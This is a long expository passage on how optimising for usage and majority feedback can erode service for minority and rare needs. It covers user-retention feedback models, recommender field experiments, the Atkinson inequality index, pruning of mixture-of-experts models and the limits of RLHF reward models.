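In one simple example, a system has to choose a single number for all users, but one group wants 1 and another wants −1. The loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and the one a user wants, and the share of each group that stays is e^(−loss). If the groups are equal in size, the system chooses 0, which gives each group a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays.

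This balance is fair but unstable. If the first group grows to 55% of users, the system moves to 0.1, and 44% of the larger group stays but only 30% of the smaller one. Even if equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the larger group's share rises to about 55.5%. The imbalance keeps growing until the system serves the larger group almost exclusively.

In the main simulation, two groups each receive 1,000 newcomers per round, and a system uses a straight line to sort their queries into two classes. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is no better than chance for the other. Users leave in proportion to the error rate. The system starts with high accuracy for both groups, but random fluctuations then leave slightly fewer users in one group, and the line shifts in favour of the other. After 500 rounds, almost no samples remain from the neglected group.

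"Nearly none" must refer to the neglected group's share of the data, because 1,000 of its members still arrive in every round. Under this retention rule, a group with an error rate of 50% settles at 2,000 users, while a group with an error rate of 1% settles at 100,000. The neglected group would then make up only 2% of users, even though equal numbers from each group try the service. Someone who saw only the 2% could easily mistake it for a lack of interest.

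More recent models show that the loop can go further, but isn't inevitable. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) consider groups that grow or shrink according to how accurately a system predicts for them, assuming no one joins from outside. They prove that if the system retrains to the best possible accuracy each time, every stable outcome leaves only one group. Average accuracy ends up at least as high as it started. Even a system that never retrains appears to improve, because the people it served badly have left.

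Real training methods fall short of the best possible accuracy, which can help groups coexist. Saig and Rosenfeld construct cases in which two groups coexist stably because data from each group corrects a mistake the system would otherwise make on the other. They also found stable coexistence in a simulation with images of handwritten digits, some deliberately mislabelled. They warn that "extinction" describes the long-run outcome, not how quickly it happens. Their model also assigns each person to exactly one group, which is rarely true of real people.

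*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to recommendations. In its model, users visit more often after a good recommendation and less often after a bad one. Users with niche tastes eventually stop visiting if the share of users with popular tastes is above a threshold. The threshold was 35% in the standard simulation, so niche users left when half of all users had popular tastes and stayed when a quarter did. But when the two groups were easy enough to tell apart, both stayed whatever their sizes.

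The threshold can also change. In one simulation, both groups visited more often until the threshold fell below the popular group's share. Niche users then gradually left, so an early check on retention would not have revealed the problem.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Nearly half of the users who mostly played niche items stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. This fits the model, but niche listeners may leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue. The complete loss of niche users is a projection from long-run simulations of the model after it was fitted to the data.

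### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising worst-case loss instead of average loss. The worst case is the least favourable reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original weights. In practice, training leaves out examples with a loss below a cut-off and squares the excess for the rest. With a cut-off of 1, an example with a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25 and one with a loss of 3 contributes 4. The worst-served users therefore have the most influence on training, and the method doesn't require data on which group anyone belongs to.

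In the two-group simulation, this method kept accuracy at about 80%, whereas under ordinary training the minority's accuracy usually collapsed after about 300 rounds. When the minority made up only 1% of the data, its accuracy under the new method was still 75%.

Another experiment tested the method on people, using a system that suggests the next word as someone types. Versions of the system were trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, with the African-American share ranging from 10% to 90%. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 1,000 workers each copied ten tweets with the help of one version. Worst-case training raised the median satisfaction of people copying the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority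 dialect.

Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. This is slight evidence that the value of a use can differ from its frequency, though the experiment wasn't designed to measure that. The experiment also didn't observe anyone leaving. Its long-run results come from a simulation based on survey answers, and participants were assigned a dialect regardless of how they normally wrote.

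The method protects only groups above a minimum size that the developer must choose, so it may miss a very small group. It can't easily distinguish a neglected minority from corrupted data or a deliberate attack, since all three produce large losses. The authors consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or university admissions. Worst-case training also responds to the size of an error, even though a small error in a medical instruction may matter more than a large one in a joke.

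Another approach is to identify the groups and require equal treatment. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, added several such rules to the same retention equation. They assume a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people by comparing a score with a cut-off. Three common rules failed to keep the groups in place:

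- using the same cut-off for both groups
- giving both groups the same rate of false positives, a version of what researchers call equal opportunity
- giving both groups the same share of positive decisions, known as statistical parity

None of these rules makes the groups' error rates equal, so if errors drive people away, the groups still leave at different rates. The paper proves that once a group's share starts to fall under these rules, it continues to fall. In the paper's simulations, a group could end up as a small minority even when it had more newcomers than the other group.

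Equalising loss works in this setting because it gives both groups the same retention rate. If a constant share π of a group stays each round and *b* newcomers arrive, the group settles at *b*/(1 − π) users. With equal numbers of newcomers, a group that keeps 95% of its users ends up eight times as large as one that keeps 60%. When π is the same for both groups, their sizes end up in the same ratio as their numbers of newcomers.

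Equalising loss across groups works only if loss is what makes people leave. A loan applicant may leave because of a rejection, even a correct one, and equal error rates wouldn't prevent that. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave, and platforms often don't know what that is. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee good service, since a system could achieve it by serving the majority worse.

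### Somewhere else to go

A user who leaves one service may find a better one, but most of the models above have only one provider. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) lets groups divide their time among several providers, each of which retrains on the users it attracts. A provider there can specialise in people the others serve badly. However, the model assumes no more providers than groups, and fixed costs make it unlikely that every small group will get its own provider.

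Specialisation can also make it harder to switch providers. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who stick with their usual provider at least half the time and otherwise choose whichever serves them best. Each provider learns only from the people who choose it. The paper proves that a provider can become arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even when one model could serve everyone well. If someone's usual service closed, the remaining ones might never have learned to serve people like them. Providers can reduce the problem by learning from their rivals' outputs, if those rivals serve the whole population well.

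The suppliers of niche content can leave too. In a simulation with a single recommender, *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) found that niche consumers and the only niche provider ended up with much lower utility than their mainstream counterparts. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models creators and users who quit for good if they get too little engagement. It shows that a system that always gives users what they like best, without regard for which creators will quit, can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the engagement it could have had. Such a platform would have a reason to support less popular creators even if engagement were its only goal.

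## Field experiments with recommender systems

In a randomized trial, researchers can observe how people respond to recommendations instead of assuming it, as they must in a mathematical model. The platform picks users at random, changes what it shows them and compares their behaviour with that of users who saw no change, which companies call an A/B test. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

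### An online shop and a podcast shelf

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed an early trial of this kind. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel of products that other people had viewed along with the one on the page. Another tenth saw a similar panel based on purchases, and everyone else saw no panel.

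Both panels concentrated sales. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without a panel, and the top five accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10%. Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche subcategories sold more in absolute terms with the panels, and lost share only because popular ones grew faster.

That second result is hard to reconcile with other figures from the same trial. The least popular three quarters of subcategories fell from 18.5% to 16% of purchases, while purchases per user rose by about 5%. Together, these figures imply that sales in those subcategories fell by about 9%. The loss of share is therefore better established than the absolute gain.

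A later trial at Spotify found the opposite effect on concentration. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) covers 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, each saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the home screen. For roughly half, a model chose the podcasts using their music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

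The personalised shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried a podcast. Among those who did, the variety of categories per listener was 11.5% lower, while the differences between listeners were 6% greater. Less popular podcasts gained too. The Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, where 0 means every podcast has equal streams and a value close to 1 means a few have nearly all of them. This figure doesn't cover podcasts outside the top 1,000, where the rarest interests would be.

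The 11.5% figure may partly reflect a change in who was listening, because the personalised shelf attracted people who would otherwise not have streamed anything, and they may have had narrower tastes to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that the variety of their listening fell too. Most of the effects shrank quickly after the trial ended.

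### Why individual and total variety can diverge

Each person's choices can narrow while the platform's total range widens. Holtz and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with four users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). If a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B, each person's range doubles but the total range falls from four items to two. The Spotify pattern is this example run backwards. Four users who all consumed A and B now consume one different item each, so each person's range halves while the platform's total range doubles.

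*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) describes how a recommender can introduce each person to new products while pushing everyone towards the same ones. The retail trial showed signs of this. With the purchase-based panel, the top five subcategories each shared buyers with an average of about 52 other subcategories, compared with 36 without it. Shoppers explored more of the shop, but their choices overlapped.

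The results also depend on what the recommender is compared with. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, so a system that favoured popular products could only add to their sales. Spotify compared personal suggestions with a list of hits, which was already about as concentrated as a selection can be. The Netflix trial by Aridor and colleagues compared two personalised systems. From February to April 2025, the company kept some subscribers on a frozen version of the recommender while the rest received 60 days of improvements.

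The improvements moved recommendations away from the top 5% of titles, mostly towards titles below the top 5% but still in the top half. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles per subscriber rose by 1.2%, about twice the increase in total plays. Variety therefore increased both for individual subscribers and overall, but the bottom half of the catalogue contributed almost nothing to the increase.

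| Trial | Compared with | Variety per person | Variety across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail, 2013 | No recommendations | No consistent change | Narrower |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts, 2019 | Popular podcasts | Narrower | Wider |
| Aridor and colleagues, films and television, 2025 | An older personalised system | Slightly wider | Wider |

The trials also measured variety differently, by subcategory, category and title, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison group. No single trial shows whether recommenders in general are good or bad for niche items. Netflix researchers estimate in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) that ranking by popularity alone, a cruder usage signal, would lower engagement at Netflix by 12% and greatly reduce variety. They checked their model against a randomized experiment, but the 12% comes from a simulation.

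### Giving little-seen items a chance

None of these trials was designed to help obscure items. Others were, and they showed users new or little-seen content to find out who likes it, which engineers call exploration. There is a theoretical case for exploration, but an ordinary A/B test tends to make it look bad. Users who see unfamiliar items engage a little less at first, while any benefit comes later and spreads to everyone. If one arm of the test turns an unknown video into a success, users in the other arm start to see it too, and the difference between the arms shrinks.

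In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a trial at Google, on a short-video platform with billions of users, in which each arm had its own share of both the users and the videos. One arm reserved some slots for new videos and those with few past interactions. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it left the reserved slots and had to compete for the other slots.

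The reserved slots more than doubled the number of videos that got over 100 further positive interactions within a week. Over three months, the numbers that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million each rose by about 50%. So the old system had been overlooking future hits as well as modest successes. The gap between the arms also widened over time, because creators in the exploration arm made more videos that found an audience.

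To see whether users gained, Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test in which they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew during the test. Satisfaction was estimated by a model that predicts survey answers. The researchers infer that a larger pool of successful videos makes users happier. This is plausible, but the test doesn't show how much obscure videos contributed, because hiding videos at random removes popular and obscure ones alike. In a third trial, which lasted six weeks, a ranking system that gave uncertain items more of a chance increased the number of satisfied daily users compared with the usual system.

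Users seem to have benefited and the range of content seems to have widened, but content counted towards that range only if it received at least 100 positive interactions, the lowest threshold for success. A repair video that 60 people urgently needed would have counted as a failure even if it had reached all of them.

Splitting the catalogue can itself reduce engagement. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month test in which some viewers saw new posts from only 10% of creators, while a comparison group saw new posts from 70%. Brief views of new posts barely changed, but deeper engagement fell, and the number of posts watched to the end fell most. An analyst who counted only brief views would have missed nearly all of this loss. Viewing time on established content rose by 0.4%.

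To test exploration, Pinterest showed some users only older content and others both older and new items. It randomly removed an equal amount of content for the second group so that neither group had a larger selection. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that better retention outweighed the short-term losses from showing unproven items. Over about two years, their changes helped raise the number of times users saw new content by 350%.

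But Pinterest can't try everything, so it stops exploring an item when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is below a threshold. If the threshold were 2%, an item that one viewer in a hundred badly needs and the rest ignore would have a rate of 1% and be dropped, unless the system could already identify the viewers who need it. Items that meet rare needs are therefore at a disadvantage even in a system designed to give unpopular items a chance.

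Gains in other recent trials are small. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that looks for logical follow-ups to what a person has watched. In a test lasting several weeks on a platform of about 100 million users, it raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%. Its developers see the second increase as broader discovery, but people who watch longer would see more videos anyway, so the mix may not have become more varied.

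A trial in China shows that a little exposure may be enough to reveal a hidden demand, and that this isn't always welcome. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign on a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. The boost stopped for each user after one clip appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

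Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The clips provided the missing data. The trial randomized only the boost, so the evidence for what the recommender learned is indirect, such as a later shift in the feed towards related content. If the explanation is right, low use can reflect low exposure. But the exploration served a taste for celebrities and reduced users' sleep, so a recommender can find an unmet demand without meeting an important need.

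### How an average can hide a loss

Even a well-run trial usually reports the average effect, and an average can rise while a small group loses badly. Suppose everyone on a site visits 10 times a week. A new design raises this to 10.2 for 99% of users but breaks something that the other 1% rely on, and their visits fall to 2. The average is now

0.99 × 10.2 + 0.01 × 2 = 10.118

The test shows a gain of 1.2%, and the company launches the design, although one user in a hundred has lost 80% of their visits.

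More data wouldn't solve this. With 100,000 users in each arm and a standard deviation of 10 visits across users, the average gain would be about 2.6 times its standard error, enough for most companies to call it a real improvement. The loss in the small group would be much easier to detect, at about 18 times its standard error, but only if someone knew which 1,000 users in each arm to look at.

At LinkedIn, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, looked for a warning sign that doesn't require anyone to name the group in advance. They borrowed the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For a usage measure *x*, such as weekly visits, it is

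*A* = 1 − [mean of *x*^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of *x*)

The index is zero when everyone has the same *x*. The number ε (epsilon) expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality, and the formula applies to any value except 1. LinkedIn's method for choosing it is to ask people how many total visits they would give up for a more even distribution. Multiplying the average by 1 − *A* gives an adjusted average, the number of visits per person that would be just as good if everyone had the same. In the example, the old design scores 10 whatever ε is, and the new one scores as follows:

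| Dislike of inequality (ε) | Adjusted average for the new design | Better than 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 10.12 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 10.09 | Yes |
| 2 | 9.80 | No |

The index reveals the damage, but whether to launch still depends on ε. LinkedIn applied it to thousands of experiments over more than a year, and each month a team met with the owners of the experiments that had the largest effects on inequality. Changes that had no effect on average often affected some users. In one case, promoting a feature did no harm to the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. The owners often hadn't intended the effects of their experiments, good or bad.

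Some changes at LinkedIn helped the least active members most. Faster pages, a version of the app for slow connections, and instant alerts about new job openings all reduced inequality. The alerts raised engagement among all members, especially those with weaker professional networks, who were less likely to hear of jobs through people they knew. LinkedIn multiplied the published percentages by a random number to keep the real ones confidential, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

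The index fails to detect harm when the people harmed are heavy users. Suppose 1% of users visit 40 times a week because they depend on one feature, and everyone else visits 10 times. A redesign removes the feature, and everyone then visits 10.4 times. The average rises from 10.3 to 10.4 and inequality falls to zero, so the redesign looks better on both measures, although the dependent users now make about three quarters fewer visits. The index also measures only inequality in how much people use the service, not in how much value they get from it.

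### Needs that don't arise during the test

Tests typically last between three days and three months, according to a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from 15 online platforms, reported in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Tests this short can still be a useful guide to average effects. Participants agreed that a short-term gain seldom turns into a long-term loss. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests that the paper cites, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

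Content quality is one of the exceptions. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality checks from the feeds of a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. If either company had stopped its test early, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about engagement, quite apart from whether engagement was the right goal.

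Rare events are another difficulty, and participants gave travel bookings as an example. If people need a service at random about once a year, only 4% of them will need it during a two-week test, and 22% during a three-month test. The rest won't yet have noticed if the service is gone.

Nearly all of these trials also concern entertainment or shopping, where a bad recommendation usually leads to a dull evening or a worse purchase. LinkedIn's job alerts are the main exception. The outcomes that come closest to measuring value are Google's predicted survey answers and Netflix's thumbs-up ratings, but neither measures how much a particular use mattered. A longer trial would catch more rare uses but would still count each one once. To learn what those uses were worth, a platform would have to ask the people who had lost access, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for chatbots.

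## Laboratory experiments on compressing and training AI models

Unlike a field trial, which measures only what users do while it runs, a laboratory experiment can test an AI model's skills whether or not anyone is using them. Researchers can remove part of a model and compare its answers to the same questions before and after, or train a model on feedback from two groups whose wishes they know exactly. Such experiments have examined compressing a model to save money and training it on the pooled judgements of many people, two steps in AI development that may favour the common case.

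### Removing parts of a network

A neural network computes its output with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Large networks are expensive to store and run, so developers compress them. Pruning sets some weights to zero, while quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. The simplest form of pruning zeroes the weights that are already closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least.

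In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image-recognition networks at each of several pruning levels. They tested the networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes that departed from the average |
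|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

About 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so the result for 30% pruning is weak evidence. At 50% pruning, average accuracy fell by less than a point, while the change in 170 classes differed from that average. Some of these classes did better than average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. Quantization damaged classes more evenly, with 119 affected by one of the harshest versions.

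Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms accuracy on the long tail of less frequent cases. Their evidence that the harm is concentrated is stronger than their evidence that it falls on rare cases. ImageNet has the same number of test images in every class, so the classes that lost accuracy weren't rare in the test. They also identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, about a tenth of the total at 90% pruning. Even unpruned networks classified only 40% of these correctly.

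Eighty-five people examined a sample and judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. But 59% of the affected images showed several objects, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label. Pruning therefore affects difficult and ambiguous cases, only some of which are rare, and a changed answer on a mislabelled photograph may harm nobody.

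### Do language models forget rare facts first?

Recent studies of language models disagree. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models. Broad academic knowledge usually survived better than detailed knowledge about particular characters. The gap was modest after quantization and wider after pruning half the weights. However, the researchers used a different test for each kind of knowledge, and the tests may differ in difficulty as well as in the obscurity of their subjects.

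In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by sorting the questions within one test by the popularity of their subjects. Three compressed models with 8 to 9 billion weights lost a larger share of well-known facts than of obscure ones. After one mild form of pruning, a model lost 19% of the obscure facts it had previously got right, but 38% to 40% of the others. It had known far fewer obscure facts to begin with, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses at a likely country or profession, which compression would leave intact. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

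Rarity therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model loses when it is compressed, and difficulty may be a better predictor. In *UniComp* (2026), a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its original score on knowledge but only 40% on reasoning.

Wu and colleagues' other results are more worrying for someone with an unusual question. Even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong, while the usual summary measures barely changed. The models' confidence in these new wrong answers often remained fairly high, so users would have had little warning.

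### Counting how often experts are used

None of these pruning methods simply counts use, but developers of mixture-of-experts models can. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, or fragment of text. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight from the router, then adds up the results. Qwen3-30B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. Using only eight saves computation, but all 128 must stay in memory. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing half of the experts reduces the memory needed to load the model from 57 to 30 gigabytes.

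To decide which experts to remove, developers run a sample of text through the model and record what happens. The simplest rule keeps the experts that the router picks most often, which makes it a usage signal inside the model. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed scoring each expert by its average contribution on the tokens for which the router picks it:

score = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output)

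Suppose the router picks expert A 10,000 times, with an average contribution of 0.1, and expert B 100 times, with an average contribution of 2. The frequency rule would keep A, but REAP would keep B because its average contribution is higher. Lasby and colleagues designed the score this way to protect experts that are rarely used but contribute a lot when they are.

They then compared the rules on several models, using samples that matched the skill being tested. These are the average coding scores, out of 100:

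| Model and share of experts removed | Original | Frequency rule | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2, 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2, 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 62.4 |

Frequency-based pruning worked well when the smallest model was pruned lightly, and it slightly outperformed REAP on mathematics even when half of that model's experts were removed. It performed extremely badly on the two largest models.

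A third rule suggests that frequency and value both matter, as they do in the rule for keeping a feature. The third rule adds up the size of an expert's outputs over the whole sample, so frequent use and large contributions both raise an expert's ranking. With half of Qwen3-Coder's experts removed, the model scored 58.0 under this rule, compared with 61.9 under REAP and 1.0 under the frequency rule. Most of the improvement over the frequency rule therefore came from measuring contribution, not from ignoring frequency.

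That rule also subtracts the value of the best substitute. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a newer method, does something similar by estimating how much a layer's output would change after an expert is removed and the surviving experts and a replacement take over. An expert with a large contribution can be safe to remove if others do nearly the same job. On two models, RAZOR beat REAP by 2.1 to 5.6 points on average across nine reasoning tasks.

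*PRIME* (2026) still gives almost no weight to experts that are almost never active, and describes them as having low utility. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It measured how active each expert in the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite was on mathematical problems, then removed the least active quarter. Performance on mathematics fell by more than 10%, even though activity had been measured on the same kind of task.

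### The sample decides which skills survive

These scores all depend on the text that developers run through the model. Liu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from a version of Qwen3-30B, using either general web text or code as the sample. They also tried their own score, which averages the size of an expert's output when the expert is active and ignores the router's weights.

| Rule for removing experts | Coding, web-text sample | Coding, code sample | Writing, web-text sample |
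|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 87.1 | 87.1 | 64.4 |
| Frequency | 0.0 | 86.2 | 63.2 |
| REAP | 59.9 | 85.2 | 60.0 |
| Average output size | 86.8 | 87.1 | 57.0 |

With the frequency rule, the choice of sample determined whether the model could program. A developer who tested only creative writing would have preferred frequency and missed the loss of coding ability. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving frequency out when future uses are unknown and keeping it when developers know the task and have a matching sample. *UMoE* (2026) also found frequency competitive with REAP when the sample came from the target field. A better scoring rule can't always compensate for the wrong sample. On a smaller model, OLMoE, the coding score fell from 34.1 to below 1 under every rule when the sample was web text.

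Other results are less alarming. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed about half the experts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b without lowering its scores. An English sample also worked well for seven languages, although performance in the other languages declined faster under heavy pruning. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), changing the subject of the sample changed about a quarter of the chosen experts but shifted final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. That method retrains the model after pruning, which may repair much of the damage.

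Developers can also spread protection more evenly. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) warns that a single ranking of experts favours whatever dominates the sample. It therefore ranks experts separately for each collection of text and takes turns among the rankings when selecting which experts to keep. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) instead gives some tokens more weight, to better capture the effect of experts that are seldom active.

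These remedies work only for needs that appear in the sample. Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 texts for most of their models. A request that arises once in 10,000 conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample that size, even if developers drew the sample from real conversations. A score based on an expert's contribution can't help if the expert is never active in the sample, and the version of REAP in *UMoE* sets such an expert's score to zero. Experts rarely specialize in one kind of request, though, and an unusual request may rely mostly on experts that common requests also use.

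The benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for rare needs. Coding was rare in the web text but is one of the most common uses of chatbots, so developers would notice its collapse at once. The experiments show convincingly that a skill missing from the sample can vanish, but not how often this happens to skills that are rare in real use, which are unlikely to have a benchmark of their own. Like usage counts, benchmarks don't measure how much each answer matters.

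### Do larger models lose less?

Removing half the experts with REAP lowered coding accuracy by an average of 6.9% on the smaller models and 1.2% on the largest, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2. But Lasby and colleagues also used a much bigger sample for the large models, and the frequency rule damaged those models most, so size alone evidently didn't protect them.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models can be worse at recovering from damage. The researchers studied six models of the same family, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on one narrow task. After reading that Mary and John went to a store and John gave someone a drink, the model has to name Mary. The researchers disabled enough of the components that retrieve the name that, if nothing else in the model had changed, the right answer's lead would have fallen by 0.5 on the model's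 internal scale.

In the smallest model, the rest of the network compensated for the whole loss. In the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 remained. This is partly because the smallest model contains components that suppress the right answer, and they suppress it less when its signal weakens. The largest model has less of this suppression to reduce.

The two results are compatible because Lasby and colleagues removed the same share of each model, while Gupta and colleagues did the same amount of damage to each. A larger model may have more duplicate parts, so that losing half of them does less damage, but it may also recover less well from whatever damage occurs. Neither experiment tested rare needs. A compression method that is harmless on a small model needs to be tested again on a large one.

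### Sixty votes against forty

Compression can remove a skill that a model already has, while training on pooled feedback influences which answers it learns to give. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

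Suppose 100 people ask the same question and there are two possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for each of 60 users | 1 | 0 |
| Gain for each of 40 users | 0 | 10 |
| Votes | 60 | 40 |
| Total gain | 60 | 400 |

A majority vote picks A, although B is worth more than six times as much, because each vote, like each click, counts the same no matter how much depends on it.

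The standard reward model assumes that people prefer A with probability

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

where *r* is the reward for each answer. To match a 60% preference for A, it sets A's reward about 0.41 higher than B's. It would learn the same gap if each of the 40 gained 1,000 from B.

The next step can turn this modest majority into almost all replies. Developers usually apply a penalty of strength β to limit how far the language model drifts from its original behaviour. If the model originally gave A and B half the time each, training moves the odds of A to 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so fewer than 2% of replies are B.

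### What a reward model learns when users differ

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse the general case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer.

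With only two answers, this is the same as majority voting. With more, it can differ in odd ways. Suppose there is also an answer C, which the 60 users like least and the 40 users rank between B and A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. So whether the minority gets its answer can depend on which other answers developers include. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. Real training has neither, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, so the match is only approximate.

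Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average gain from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the example, if each of the 40 gained 0.1 from B instead of 10, B's total would be 4 and A would be the better answer. But everyone would vote as before, so an algorithm given only the votes would have to return the same answer in both cases.

The reward model generally ranks answers correctly when people's tastes vary around the average in the same random pattern for every answer. Rare but important needs don't fit this condition, because one answer matters enormously to a few people.

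Human inconsistency can also help, because people with a weak preference may sometimes choose the other answer, while those with a strong preference hardly ever do. If users in the example chose according to the formula above, with their gains as rewards, the 60 would pick A only 73% of the time and the 40 would almost always pick B, so B would win with 56% of the votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that assuming this kind of inconsistency gives much less pessimistic limits on how far training falls short of the best average gain. But inconsistency doesn't always prevent the worse result. If the 60 gained 3 from A instead of 1, they would pick it 95% of the time and A would win with 57%, even though B would still be worth more than twice as much in total.

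Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

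The problem depends largely on relevant context being hidden from the reward model. If a student mentions a low family income, the model can learn that information about grants is the better answer. The problem remains for students who don't mention their income because they don't know it is relevant, and for requests so unusual that the training data contains few like them. Stronger preferences also don't always deserve more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

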